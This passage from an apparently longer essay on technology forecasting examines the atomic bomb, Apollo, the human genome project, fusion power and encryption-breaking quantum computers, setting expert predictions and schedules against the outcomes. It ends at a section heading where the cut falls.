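The simplest bomb design was a gun that fired one piece of fuel into another to exceed the critical mass. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, found that plutonium from reactors contained too much of the isotope plutonium-240. Neutrons that this isotope gives off spontaneously would have started the reaction before the two pieces had fully met. On 17 July the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun. The only alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball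 of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough to be critical. Implosion then "looked like a long shot", according to the US Department of Energy's history of the project.

Three weeks later General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave the army a new timetable. He promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945, and implosion bombs in the second quarter of that year if the experiments went well. An American aircraft dropped the gun bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The first implosion device exploded on 16 July, two weeks after the end of the second quarter. Both forecasts were good, but Groves made them only a year ahead, when the factories were already running or under construction, and he attached a condition to the riskier one.

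The explosion of 16 July was a test called Trinity in the New Mexico desert. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes implosion as so different from existing practice that by late 1943 the laboratory saw no alternative to a full test. The explosives had to compress the plutonium evenly from all sides, and a small fault could spoil the result. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, also feared that if the bomb failed over enemy territory, the enemy would recover the plutonium.

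The laboratory never tested the gun bomb as a whole. Its design was simple, and according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, enriched uranium was too scarce to use in a test that the physicists thought unnecessary. Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos, writes in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* that they had tested every component. In the "Dragon" experiments they had also dropped a slug of uranium through a larger assembly, which produced a very brief explosive chain reaction. Carr calls the bomb's success "a mathematical certainty". That slightly overstates the case, because the physicists could be confident that the bomb would explode but not of how powerful the explosion would be. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) notes that nobody built a bare critical assembly of uranium-235 until 1951, and only about 1.4 per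 cent of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb split.

### What the early dismissals prove

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the cases of Rutherford and Fermi to argue that people should not bet their lives on an eminent scientist's confident denial. Yudkowsky had used both cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Both writers also cite Wilbur Wright, who reportedly told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and then flew in 1903.

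Yudkowsky claims that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who are about to build them. He thinks people who say "fifty years" usually mean "I don't see how to do it", which can be true of an inventor two years before success as well as fifty. People outside the leading project know less, so their estimates deserve even less weight.

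Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, replies that each case is less clear than it sounds. Rutherford's remark helped provoke the discovery that refuted it, and some historians suspect he was deliberately playing down a possible weapon. Fermi's ten per cent estimate may have been well calibrated. Wright told his story in a 1908 speech, and he may have embellished it or been describing a moment of frustration. Hiroshima surprised the public, but Aird notes that wartime secrecy made the bomb an unusual case.

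He also objects to how the cases were chosen. Suppose scientists have confidently dismissed a thousand technologies. With 99 per cent accuracy they would have been wrong ten times, and with 1 per cent accuracy, 990 times. A writer who needs three or four mistaken dismissals could find them in either case, so such examples are almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong.

Commenters on Aird's post were not persuaded by its treatment of Rutherford and Fermi. They argued that if a dismissal can inspire the invention it dismisses, technology is even harder to predict. They added that a listener who hears "remote possibility" from an expert who means ten per cent is misled, even if ten per cent is a sound estimate. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a 2025 restatement on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks what physical argument Fermi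 had for a number as low as ten per cent. He probably had none that could settle the question, because the answer depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Experiments later in 1939 showed that the number was more than two.

Aird is right that three or four hand-picked cases cannot support Yudkowsky's "very often". Ord's narrower claim needs only a few clear failures, and Aird says he agrees with it. Neither side counts the forecasts of James Chadwick and the National Academy's committee, who by late 1941 were highly confident, correctly, that a bomb could be built. Expert opinion became a good guide only after Fermi's estimate, once physicists had measured the number of neutrons released in fission and found a design whose success depended mainly on quantities they could measure.

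### The Moon landing

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The country's only human spaceflight had been Alan Shepard's 15-minute suborbital flight three weeks earlier. The Soviet Union had put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April and hit the Moon with an uncrewed probe in 1959.

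The theory was much older. A rocket moves forward by throwing material backward, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the equation for it in 1903:

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the change in the rocket's speed, v is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass before the engine fires, m₁ is its mass afterwards, and ln is the natural logarithm. Turned round, the equation gives the mass ratio, m₀/m₁, that a journey needs:

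m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v)

To leave Earth orbit for the Moon, a spacecraft must gain about 3.1 kilometres per second. An engine that burns hydrogen and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.1 kilometres per second. The ratio of the mass before the burn to the mass after it is therefore e^(3.1/4.1), or about 2.1, so slightly more than half of the mass in orbit must be propellant. Apollo 11 had roughly 135 tonnes in Earth orbit, which leaves about 63 tonnes after the burn. The spacecraft made up about 44 tonnes of that, and most of the rest was the nearly empty rocket stage.

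This calculation showed in 1961 that a Moon flight required a very large rocket but no new physics. It also shows why the choice of route mattered. Descending from lunar orbit and climbing back requires a total change in speed of about 4 kilometres per second, and the engines' exhaust speed is about 3 kilometres per second. Each tonne that makes the round trip therefore needs almost four tonnes in lunar orbit. The crew can save a great deal of weight by landing in a small separate craft and leaving their heat shield and the fuel for the journey home in orbit. But they must then find the main ship and dock with it while 380,000 kilometres from any help on Earth.

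When Kennedy spoke, NASA had not decided how to land people on the Moon. It chose the separate lander in July 1962, although no two spacecraft had ever docked, and astronauts first did so in March 1966. No hydrogen-fuelled rocket had flown at the time of the speech, so the exhaust speed of 4.1 kilometres per second was also a forecast. Doctors did not know whether people could work after a week or more of weightlessness. Some scientists thought a lander might sink into deep dust, a worry that lasted until uncrewed probes landed safely in 1966.

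The F-1 engines of the first stage caused the most persistent problem. Pressure waves in the burning fuel could destroy an engine in a fraction of a second, and no theory predicted which designs would be stable. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to create the waves, and redesigned the metal plate that sprayed in the fuel until the waves died away. This took years, but each test gave a clear result within seconds, and the programme could continue after a failed design destroyed an engine.

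Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline, although a fire on the launch pad in 1967 had killed three astronauts and stopped crewed flights for more than a year and a half. The programme cost about $25 billion. In 1959 NASA's own long-range plan had put a crewed landing some time after 1970. Scientists learned little between that plan and Kennedy's speech that made the Moon easier to reach, but NASA's budget grew roughly fivefold in the four years after 1961. When a project's remaining problems are mostly engineering, predicting when it will finish depends largely on predicting its budget.

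### The human genome

The Human Genome Project officially began in October 1990. It planned to read all of the roughly three billion chemical units in human DNA in 15 years, for about $3 billion. That budget also had to pay for maps of the chromosomes and studies of other species.

Biologists already knew how to read DNA. Frederick Sanger had published a workable method in 1977, and by 1990 researchers had sequenced a virus of about 230,000 letters. The human genome was some 13,000 times longer, and the project could not afford to sequence it at 1990 prices of several dollars a letter. In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council had therefore recommended making maps first and leaving most of the sequencing until better machines had brought the cost down. The plan also funded research to lower that cost.

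Sanger's method reads only several hundred letters at a time, so laboratories copied the DNA, cut the copies at random into overlapping fragments, read the fragments, and used computers to match the overlaps. Random cutting leaves some letters unread. If the fragments cover each letter c times on average, they miss a share of about e^(−c). That is 0.7 per cent, or 20 million letters, with fivefold coverage, and 0.005 per cent, or about 140,000 letters, with tenfold coverage. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of work grind, since a predictable amount of further reading closes the gaps.

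Anyone could count the letters sequenced, so managers could compare laboratories, calculate the cost per letter and see how much remained. In 1998, eight years into the fifteen-year project, the laboratories had finished only about 6 per cent of the sequence. At that rate, they would have needed more than another century. To finish by 2003, they had to work about 25 times as fast as their average so far. They could show that this was realistic because they were starting to use automated machines whose output and cost per letter anyone could check. Competition also helped, as a new company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome in three years, and the public project brought its target forward from 2005 to 2003.

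The Human Genome Project announced a rough draft in June 2000 and declared the work finished in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan and slightly under budget. The technical standard for "finished" included fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and coverage of about 99 per cent of the regions that contain most genes. Roughly 8 per cent of the whole genome was still unread.

Much of the missing part consists of short sequences repeated thousands of times. Fragments from such a region look alike, so nobody can tell where they belong. Reading more fragments with the same machines does not help. Researchers needed machines that read tens of thousands of letters at once, so that a single fragment could span many repeats or reach past them. In 2022 the international Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first complete sequence, from cells that had no Y chromosome. It published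 the sequence of the Y chromosome in 2023.

A forecaster who predicted in 1990 that the human genome would be complete by 2005 was either two years too cautious or 17 years too optimistic, depending on what she meant by "complete". The number of DNA letters read measured progress only on the sequence. When President Bill Clinton announced the draft in 2000, he said it would revolutionise the treatment of most human diseases, but there was no comparable count for progress towards that goal.

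### The six questions at the time of commitment

The table applies the six questions to each programme at about the time its government committed serious money.

| Question | Atomic bomb, 1941–42 | Moon landing, 1961 | Human genome, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does theory permit it? | Yes, though the critical mass was uncertain | Yes, by the rocket equation | Yes |
| Is there an existence proof? | No; the first chain reaction came in December 1942 | In part: a probe had hit the Moon and a man had orbited the Earth | In part: complete sequences of viruses |
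| Is there a measurable threshold? | Yes, a nuclear explosion | Yes, a person lands and returns alive | Yes, letters read at a set error rate, but "finished" left out 8 per cent |
| Does anybody know a route? | Yes for uranium; for plutonium the planned route failed | In outline; NASA chose among three routes in 1962 | Yes, but at too high a cost |
| Is there a trend or reference class? | No useful one | Rockets were growing fast, but no similar project existed | Yes, a falling cost per letter |
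| How had earlier dates fared? | Almost nobody had given one | NASA's 1959 plan said after 1970, which was too late | Little record; the plan's own date proved slightly late |

When the bomb project began, it had no known existence proof and no useful trend to extrapolate. (Natural chain reactions had run in uranium deposits at Oklo, in present-day Gabon, about two billion years earlier, but nobody discovered this until 1972.) Strong theory and measured constants made up for the lack of both. In all three programmes, the theory was firm, the people doing the work knew what threshold they had to reach, and at least one route left mostly laborious but routine work.

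But these programmes are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often projects with the same advantages fail. In March 1961, two months before his Moon speech, Kennedy cancelled an American effort to build a nuclear-powered bomber. It had lasted about 15 years and cost around $1 billion. The aircraft was physically possible, and a working reactor had already flown aboard a bomber, although it did not drive the engines. The designers never found a way to shield the crew from radiation without making the aircraft too heavy to be useful. Fission was discovered in Germany, but the country ended the war without a working reactor.

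Aird's objection to the list of failed dismissals also applies to a list of successes. To estimate the chance that a well-founded programme succeeds, a researcher would have to list every such programme when it was funded, including those that few people now remember.

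## Fusion power

A fusion power station would generate electricity from the heat released when light atomic nuclei join. Physicists worked out in the 1930s that this reaction powers the Sun, and since 1955 they have known roughly what conditions the fuel must reach. Scientists and governments have forecast dates for fusion electricity for about seventy years, but nobody has sold electricity from fusion yet.

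### The conditions for fusion

The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron carries four fifths of the energy, and a power station would catch the neutron in a thick wall and use the heat to drive a turbine. The helium nucleus carries the other fifth, which can stay in the fuel and keep it hot.

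Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse often enough to be useful only at around 100 million degrees or more. Fuel this hot is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and no solid container can hold it. Most large machines hold it with magnetic fields in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart.

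The Sun shows that fusion is possible, but only in the limited way that birds showed flight was possible. Gravity holds the Sun's plasma together, and its core produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, roughly as much as a compost heap. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, is meant to produce about 2,000 times as much per cubic metre. The hydrogen bomb, first tested in 1952, showed that people could start fusion on Earth, but it needs a fission bomb to set it off.

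In 1955 John Lawson, who worked at Britain's atomic energy laboratory, calculated the conditions under which a plasma would release more energy than it took to heat. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains and extends his argument. A hot plasma loses energy as X-rays. Fusion heating and X-ray losses both grow with the square of the density, so temperature alone determines which is larger. For deuterium and tritium, the heating is larger only above about 50 million degrees.

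Heat also leaks out of the plasma. The energy confinement time, τ, is the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which heat leaks away. Leaving out the X-rays, a plasma keeps itself hot if:

n²RE/4 ≥ 3nT/τ

The left side is the heating from helium nuclei, and the right side is the leak. Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature, E is the energy of each helium nucleus, and R is a reaction rate that rises steeply with temperature. Rearranging gives:

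n × T × τ ≥ 12T²/(RE)

The left side is now the triple product, which is density times temperature times confinement time. The right side depends only on temperature and is lowest at about 160 million degrees. With X-rays included, Wurzel and Hsu calculate that a plasma at that temperature needs a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ to release as much energy as it absorbs, and 2.9 × 10²¹ for ignition, when it no longer needs outside heating. The units are nuclei per cubic metre, times thousands of electronvolts, times seconds. These requirements are the Lawson criterion, and forecasters of superintelligence have no agreed number like it.

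Density and confinement time can make up for each other. ITER is designed to hold heat for 3.7 seconds in a plasma about 250,000 times less dense than air. A laser-driven pellet is about a hundred billion times denser than ITER's plasma and lasts about a tenth of a billionth of a second. Density and confinement time can't make up for a low temperature in the same way, because nuclei hardly fuse at all if the plasma is too cool.

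### How far the machines have come

In 1969 the Soviet tokamak T-3 reached a triple product of 2.0 × 10¹⁶, about 145,000 times too small for ignition. By 1995 the American tokamak TFTR had reached 7.9 × 10²⁰, within a factor of four of the value needed. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports both figures. Between the two results, the record doubled every 1.7 years on average, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip under Moore's law. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1995 would have expected ignition by about 1999, but by 2025 no tokamak had exceeded TFTR's result.

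The trend had depended on governments building ever larger tokamaks, because a larger plasma usually keeps its heat longer. After TFTR and its European and Japanese rivals, the next big step was ITER, which is still unfinished.

The triple product is also an imperfect guide to energy output. Physicists measure output by the scientific gain, the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy sent into the plasma or target. TFTR's record plasma had a gain of only 0.16, partly because its temperature was about three times the optimum. In 1997 the European tokamak JET had a lower triple product but reached a gain of 0.63, still the highest for any tokamak.

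The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser in California, was the first machine to exceed a gain of 1. It fires 192 beams into a small metal can, whose walls give off X-rays that crush a capsule of fuel. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. NIF's best result since then came on 7 April 2025. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, 2.08 megajoules of laser energy produced 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13.

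NIF's earlier results were a poor guide to how soon this would happen. In late 2019 its best gain was about 0.03, and a straight-line projection of the gains up to then would have put success many decades away. Between March and August 2021 the triple product rose by only about 15 per cent, but the gain rose tenfold, from 0.07 to 0.69. The fuel had become hot enough for the helium nuclei it produced to heat it further, which caused more fusion and more heat.

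### Gain, net electricity and competitive electricity

NIF's laser draws about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the record shot released only about 3 per cent of the energy that the facility used. A power station has to produce enough electricity to run its own heating system and still have some left to sell. Suppose its turbines turn a share a of the heat into electricity, and its heating system delivers a share b of the electricity it uses to the fuel. If the scientific gain is Q, each unit of electricity that the station feeds back to itself leaves this much to sell:

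a × b × (Q + 1) − 1

If a power station turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, and its heating system delivers 50 per cent of the electricity it uses to the fuel, the station breaks even when fusion releases 4 times the energy delivered, a gain of 4. At a gain of 20, it can sell 3.2 units of electricity for each unit it feeds back. Lasers waste more electricity. With a laser that is 10 per cent efficient, the station breaks even at a gain of 24 and needs a gain of about 100 to sell three units for each one it uses. These efficiencies are illustrative, but they fit Wurzel and Hsu's estimate that practical power will probably require a gain of about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers. NIF's laser is about 0.7 per cent efficient, so a station using it would need a gain of about 365 to break even.

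NIF's owners do not plan to go that far. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that damage to the optics has temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. An upgrade due to start operating in 2032 should raise this to 2.6 megajoules and the yield to more than 30 megajoules, a gain of about 12. The American government approved the upgrade for work on nuclear weapons.

A fusion station that sells electricity may still fail commercially if it costs too much to build or breaks down too often. It would also have to compete with solar power, whose price has been falling and may keep falling while engineers build the first fusion stations. Fission reactors first produced net electricity in the 1950s, but their electricity later became more expensive.

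### The forecasts of 1955 and 1976

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He predicted that people would be making electricity from fusion by 1975 and, according to Time's *The Atomic Future*, insisted that this was a conservative estimate. He had almost no data. Two years later Britain's leading machine, ZETA, reached a triple product about three million times too small for ignition.

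Bhabha may have been reasoning from fission, which went from discovery to a working reactor in four years. According to Modern Power Systems, another nuclear spokesman of the time said that new technologies normally took about twenty years to come into practical use. This was an outside view, but it was probably based only on technologies that had already succeeded. The magazine also reports that when somebody asked Bhabha at the next conference how long fusion would now take, he answered "twenty minus two". He kept to his original date, whereas later forecasters often named one that was still twenty or thirty years away.

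The American government's 1976 plan was more careful. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran the country's fusion research, estimated when each of five levels of spending would lead to a demonstration power station. With the most effort that planners thought they could use effectively, the station would run in 1990. With a moderately growing budget, it would run in 2005. If spending stayed roughly level, they thought it might never run. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration station around 2000, but did not provide the money. Spending fell during the 1980s and then stayed for decades below even the level at which planners had thought the station might never run.

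### ITER's moving date

ITER is a joint project of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. It will not generate electricity. The partners signed the treaty in 2006. Their schedules since then have given the following dates for the start of research or for "first plasma", when the machine first makes a plasma of any kind.

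| Schedule set | Date given | Years ahead | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | Original schedule |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | Late design work and construction |
| About 2012 | 2020 | 8 | An earthquake in Japan damaged facilities for testing parts |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | Poor management and an unrealistic earlier schedule |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | The pandemic, faulty parts, a halt by the nuclear regulator, and a decision to start with a more complete machine |

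Physics World gives 2016 as ITER's original start date, while Nuclear Engineering International gives 2018, probably because the partners had already revised the date once by 2010. Either way, ITER's planned start was about ten years away in both 2006 and 2024.

ITER's *First plasma* (2016) describes how hundreds of engineers and schedulers spent nearly 18 months preparing the project's 2016 schedule, combining information from manufacturers in more than twenty countries. The project's council called the result "challenging but technically achievable". Within four years, managers knew that they would miss it. Their inside view had been about as thorough as an inside view can be, but they could not allow time for specific faults that had not yet been found.

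One such fault was in the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the superconducting magnets. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that tests in late 2021 found a leak in the shield's cooling pipes. Chlorine left over from silver-plating, together with stress from bending and welding, had cracked the steel. Engineers decided to replace all the pipes and had to remove a section of the reactor that was already installed. The large steel sectors that form the plasma chamber also did not fit together well enough to weld. Repairing their edges took three years, though neither fault involved any uncertainty about fusion itself.

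The slip from 2025 to 2034 makes the latest delay look worse than it is. *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, in Physics World, quotes ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, as saying that the first plasma of 2025 would have been "rather symbolic". The old plan had a long period of further assembly after it. The date for using deuterium and tritium, without which ITER cannot reach its goal, moved by only four years, from 2035 to 2039. But the July 2010 schedule had set that date for March 2027, so it slipped by 12 years between 2010 and 2024.

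ITER has kept to its latest schedule so far. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that by October 2026 all nine sectors had reached the site and workers had installed six of them, almost half a year early. The project still aims to start research in 2034, reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and begin operating with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Two years on schedule are weak evidence that it will meet those dates. When the council approved the earlier 2025 date, ITER's *It's now official* (2016) also reported that the project had met every milestone to date on or ahead of schedule.

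### Was fusion short of money?

Supporters of fusion often reply that the early forecasts failed because governments never funded the work. Their best evidence is the 1976 plan, whose dates depended on budgets that governments never provided. The absence of a power station in 1990 or 2005 therefore does not show that the planners were wrong. The triple product rose quickly while governments were building larger tokamaks and stalled when they stopped, which also fits this explanation.

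But because the planners never got the money, nobody tested their dates, which assumed that each machine would work more or less as intended. The planners were also asking for funds, which gave them a reason to be optimistic about the results. In the years after the plan, physicists found that heating the plasma more strongly made tokamaks lose heat faster. In 1982 a German team unexpectedly discovered a way to run a tokamak that roughly doubled the confinement time, and ITER's design relies on it. A bigger budget might have brought that discovery forward, but the planners in 1976 could not have scheduled it.

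NIF reached its goal late even though the American government paid for the complete machine. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) notes that a gain above 1 had been the goal since 2009. Computer models had predicted success within the first few years, but it took thirteen. Real capsules collapsed less evenly than simulated ones, and scientists had to find out why by trial and error.

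ITER's funders had contributed about $22 billion by 2024, according to Qubit's *Éveket késik az ITER, a világ legnagyobb fúziósenergia-reaktora, de megéri rá várni* (2024). The project's worst delays came from defective parts and from the difficulty of coordinating seven partners that each make pieces of the same machine, though more money might have paid for better inspections.

Lack of money therefore explains part of the delay, probably including much of the thirty-year gap after TFTR. But it does not show that the planners' dates were right, and it does not excuse Bhabha's forecast, which was not conditional on funding. A bigger budget sped up Apollo, but fusion still had unsolved physics problems in 1976.

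### The private companies

Private investment now provides a second test of how much money can advance fusion. In February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency's database listed 66 private fusion projects, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire*. The best funded company is Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) in Massachusetts, which has raised $4 billion. It is building a tokamak called SPARC, which is much smaller than ITER but has stronger magnets made from a newer kind of superconductor. The pressure a magnetic field can hold grows with the square of its strength, and fusion power grows with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field can therefore give up to sixteen times as much power from the same volume. SPARC's design figures imply a triple product of about 6 × 10²¹, nearly eight times TFTR's record.

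CFS originally planned to run SPARC in 2025 and now says 2027. At a trade show in January 2026, its marketing chief, Joe Paluska, said that SPARC was roughly 70 per cent complete. He rejected the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away, telling the Los Angeles Times, "It's actually two years away" (*The 'Power Move'*, 2026). He meant switching on SPARC, which will not make electricity, whereas the joke is about power stations.

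At the end of July, the company's head, Bob Mumgaard, said that construction was 80 per cent complete and that he had no update on the date (Power Magazine, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). If work continues at the same pace, the company will finish construction around September 2027. This estimate is rough, because the last tasks may be harder than the earlier ones, but it leaves little time for testing before the end of the year. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article on the company's website, Shankland (2026) says that SPARC will be the next machine after NIF to exceed a gain of 1. The physics makes this plausible, but the company is not a neutral judge, because it is still raising money.

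The dates for selling electricity are less certain. CFS plans to open its first power station, ARC, in Virginia in the 2030s. Another American company, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. In February 2026 Helion announced that it had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees. This is close to the best temperature, but temperature is only one part of the triple product. By 2025 several other companies had published triple products hundreds or thousands of times too small for ignition. They chose designs they hope will be cheaper to build if they work.

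In a 2023 survey cited by Qubit, more than half of fusion companies expected a fusion station to supply a grid by 2035. Barabaschi, who runs a public fusion project that these companies hope to overtake, doubts that commercial fusion will arrive by 2040, even if somebody proved today that it could work. His estimate allows time to design, license and build a station after a successful experiment, whereas many of the companies plan to do much of that work in parallel with their experiments.

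### The six questions for fusion

The answers depend on whether the goal is a scientific gain above 1 or electricity that people will choose to buy.

| Question | Scientific gain above 1 | Competitive electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Does theory permit it? | Yes | Yes for net electricity; physics does not settle the cost |
| Is there an existence proof? | Yes, NIF since 2022 | No |
| Is there a measurable threshold? | Yes, energy out against heating energy in | Yes, the price of rival electricity, but it moves |
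| Does anybody know a route? | Yes, with lasers; probably with tokamaks | In outline, with major parts untested |
| Is there a trend or reference class? | A fast trend in tokamaks until 1995, then none | No cost record; fission is the closest comparison |
| How have earlier dates fared? | Usually too early, often by a decade or more | Every date that has passed was too early |

The fuel supply is one of the untested parts. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. A station producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 55 kilograms a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. It would have to make more by surrounding the plasma with a wall containing lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when a neutron hits it. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons escape or hit other materials.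 The wall therefore also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that gives off extra neutrons when struck. Engineers have designed such walls, but nobody has run a fusion machine on tritium that the machine produced.

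## Quantum computers that can break encryption

A quantum computer calculates by using the quantum behaviour of physical systems, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large, reliable quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that the internet came to rely on. Nobody has built such a machine, but researchers can calculate what it would need. Their estimate of its size fell by a factor of about a thousand between 2010 and 2025, whereas the Lawson criterion for fusion has hardly changed since 1955.

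### Shor's algorithm

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both, with a number called an amplitude attached to each. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the amplitudes determine how likely each result is. A group of n qubits has an amplitude for every possible string of n zeros and ones, so 300 qubits have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a measurement returns only one string, so a useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of useless answers cancel out, as waves can, before the measurement.

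A user of the encryption system RSA publishes a large number N and keeps secret the two prime numbers that multiply to give N. Anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. In RSA-2048, N is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 digits, and nobody knows how to factor such a number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

Shor turned factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, illustrate this with N = 77. The example uses one possible starting number, 18, and takes the remainders when its powers are divided by 77. These run 18, 16, 57 and so on, reach 1 at the thirtieth power, and then repeat, so the period is 30. Raising 18 to half the period, 18¹⁵, leaves a remainder of 43. The numbers on either side of 43 are 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44, which shares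 the factor 11, giving 77 = 7 × 11.

The method works because 18³⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 77 and equals (18¹⁵ − 1) × (18¹⁵ + 1). Neither bracket is a multiple of 77, so each must be a multiple of one of 77's two prime factors. At least half of all starting numbers work, but some fail. For example, the remainders of the powers of 15 on division by 77 repeat every 5 steps. Because 5 is odd, it can't be halved, and one has to choose another starting number.

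For a 2,048-bit number, the period can be hundreds of digits long, and an ordinary computer has no fast way to find it. A quantum computer puts qubits into a combination of all possible exponents and calculates the remainders for all of them together. The quantum Fourier transform then cancels the amplitudes except near multiples of one divided by the period. A measurement gives one of those multiples, and after a few runs an ordinary computer can work out the period.

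### Error correction and the threshold theorem

Heat, stray fields and imperfect control signals disturb qubits and cause errors. Pappalardo and colleagues say that breaking RSA-2048 with Shor's algorithm requires billions of error-free operations, while a machine without error correction can manage thousands.

Engineers therefore spread the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The best-studied method, the surface code, arranges physical qubits in a square grid. About half hold the data, and engineers use the others to check repeatedly whether neighbouring data qubits are consistent with each other, without revealing the data. An ordinary computer uses the results to work out where errors have probably occurred.

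The size of the grid is given by the code distance, d, and the grid contains 2d² − 1 physical qubits. A code of distance d can repair any (d − 1)/2 errors, so it takes at least one more than that, (d + 1)/2, to defeat it. If p is the physical error rate, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to:

(p/p₀)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p₀ is the threshold. A larger grid makes fewer logical errors when p is below p₀ but more when p is above p₀, where the added qubits introduce errors faster than the code can correct them. Each time d rises by two, the exponent rises by one and the logical error rate falls by a factor Λ of about p₀/p.

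In the late 1990s several groups proved versions of the threshold theorem. According to the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), the theorem means that when the physical error rate is below a threshold, engineers can in principle make the logical error rate as low as they like by using larger codes. The proofs assume that errors in different places are independent or only weakly linked. Simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) put the threshold for the surface code at a physical error rate of about 0.7 to 0.8 per cent. Experimenters could therefore aim for a known error rate on small devices decades before anyone could build a large one.

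### Willow

Google's Willow processor reached that goal in 2024. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) compared surface codes with d = 3, 5 and 7 on a 105-qubit chip. The logical error rate fell by a factor of Λ = 2.14 with each increase of two in d, reaching 0.143 per cent per cycle of error correction at d = 7. The d = 7 logical qubit kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

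These two numbers give an estimate of how large a logical qubit must be to make only one error in a million cycles. The measured rate, 0.143 per cent, is 1,430 times too high. Each increase of 2 in the distance d divides the rate by 2.14, so nine increases would divide it by about 940 and ten by about 2,000. The distance must therefore rise from 7 to 27, and a grid with d = 27 has 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits. Google's team gives the same figure.

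The calculation assumes that Λ stays at 2.14 in grids much larger than any the team had tested. Simulations up to d = 11 agreed reasonably well with the experiment. To test larger distances, the team ran a simpler code, which corrects only one of the two basic kinds of quantum error, up to d = 29. Errors fell steeply at first, but beyond d = 15 the improvement slowed, and the error rate seemed to level off at about one in ten billion. About once an hour, a burst of errors affected some 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the team could not explain why. On Google's earlier processors, the error rate had levelled off at about one in a million because of a different kind of burst, which engineers largely fixed by changing the circuits. They may fix this one too, but nobody can predict when while its cause is unknown.

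Factoring RSA-2048 requires a far lower error rate, about one in 10¹⁵ per cycle. With Λ at 2.14, the same arithmetic gives d = 81 and about 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, even if the bursts disappear. Better physical qubits would greatly reduce this overhead. By the scaling formula, halving the physical error rate would double Λ and cut the logical error rate at d = 7 to a sixteenth. A logical error rate of one in a million would then need only d = 15, or 449 physical qubits instead of 1,457.

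### The falling estimate for RSA-2048

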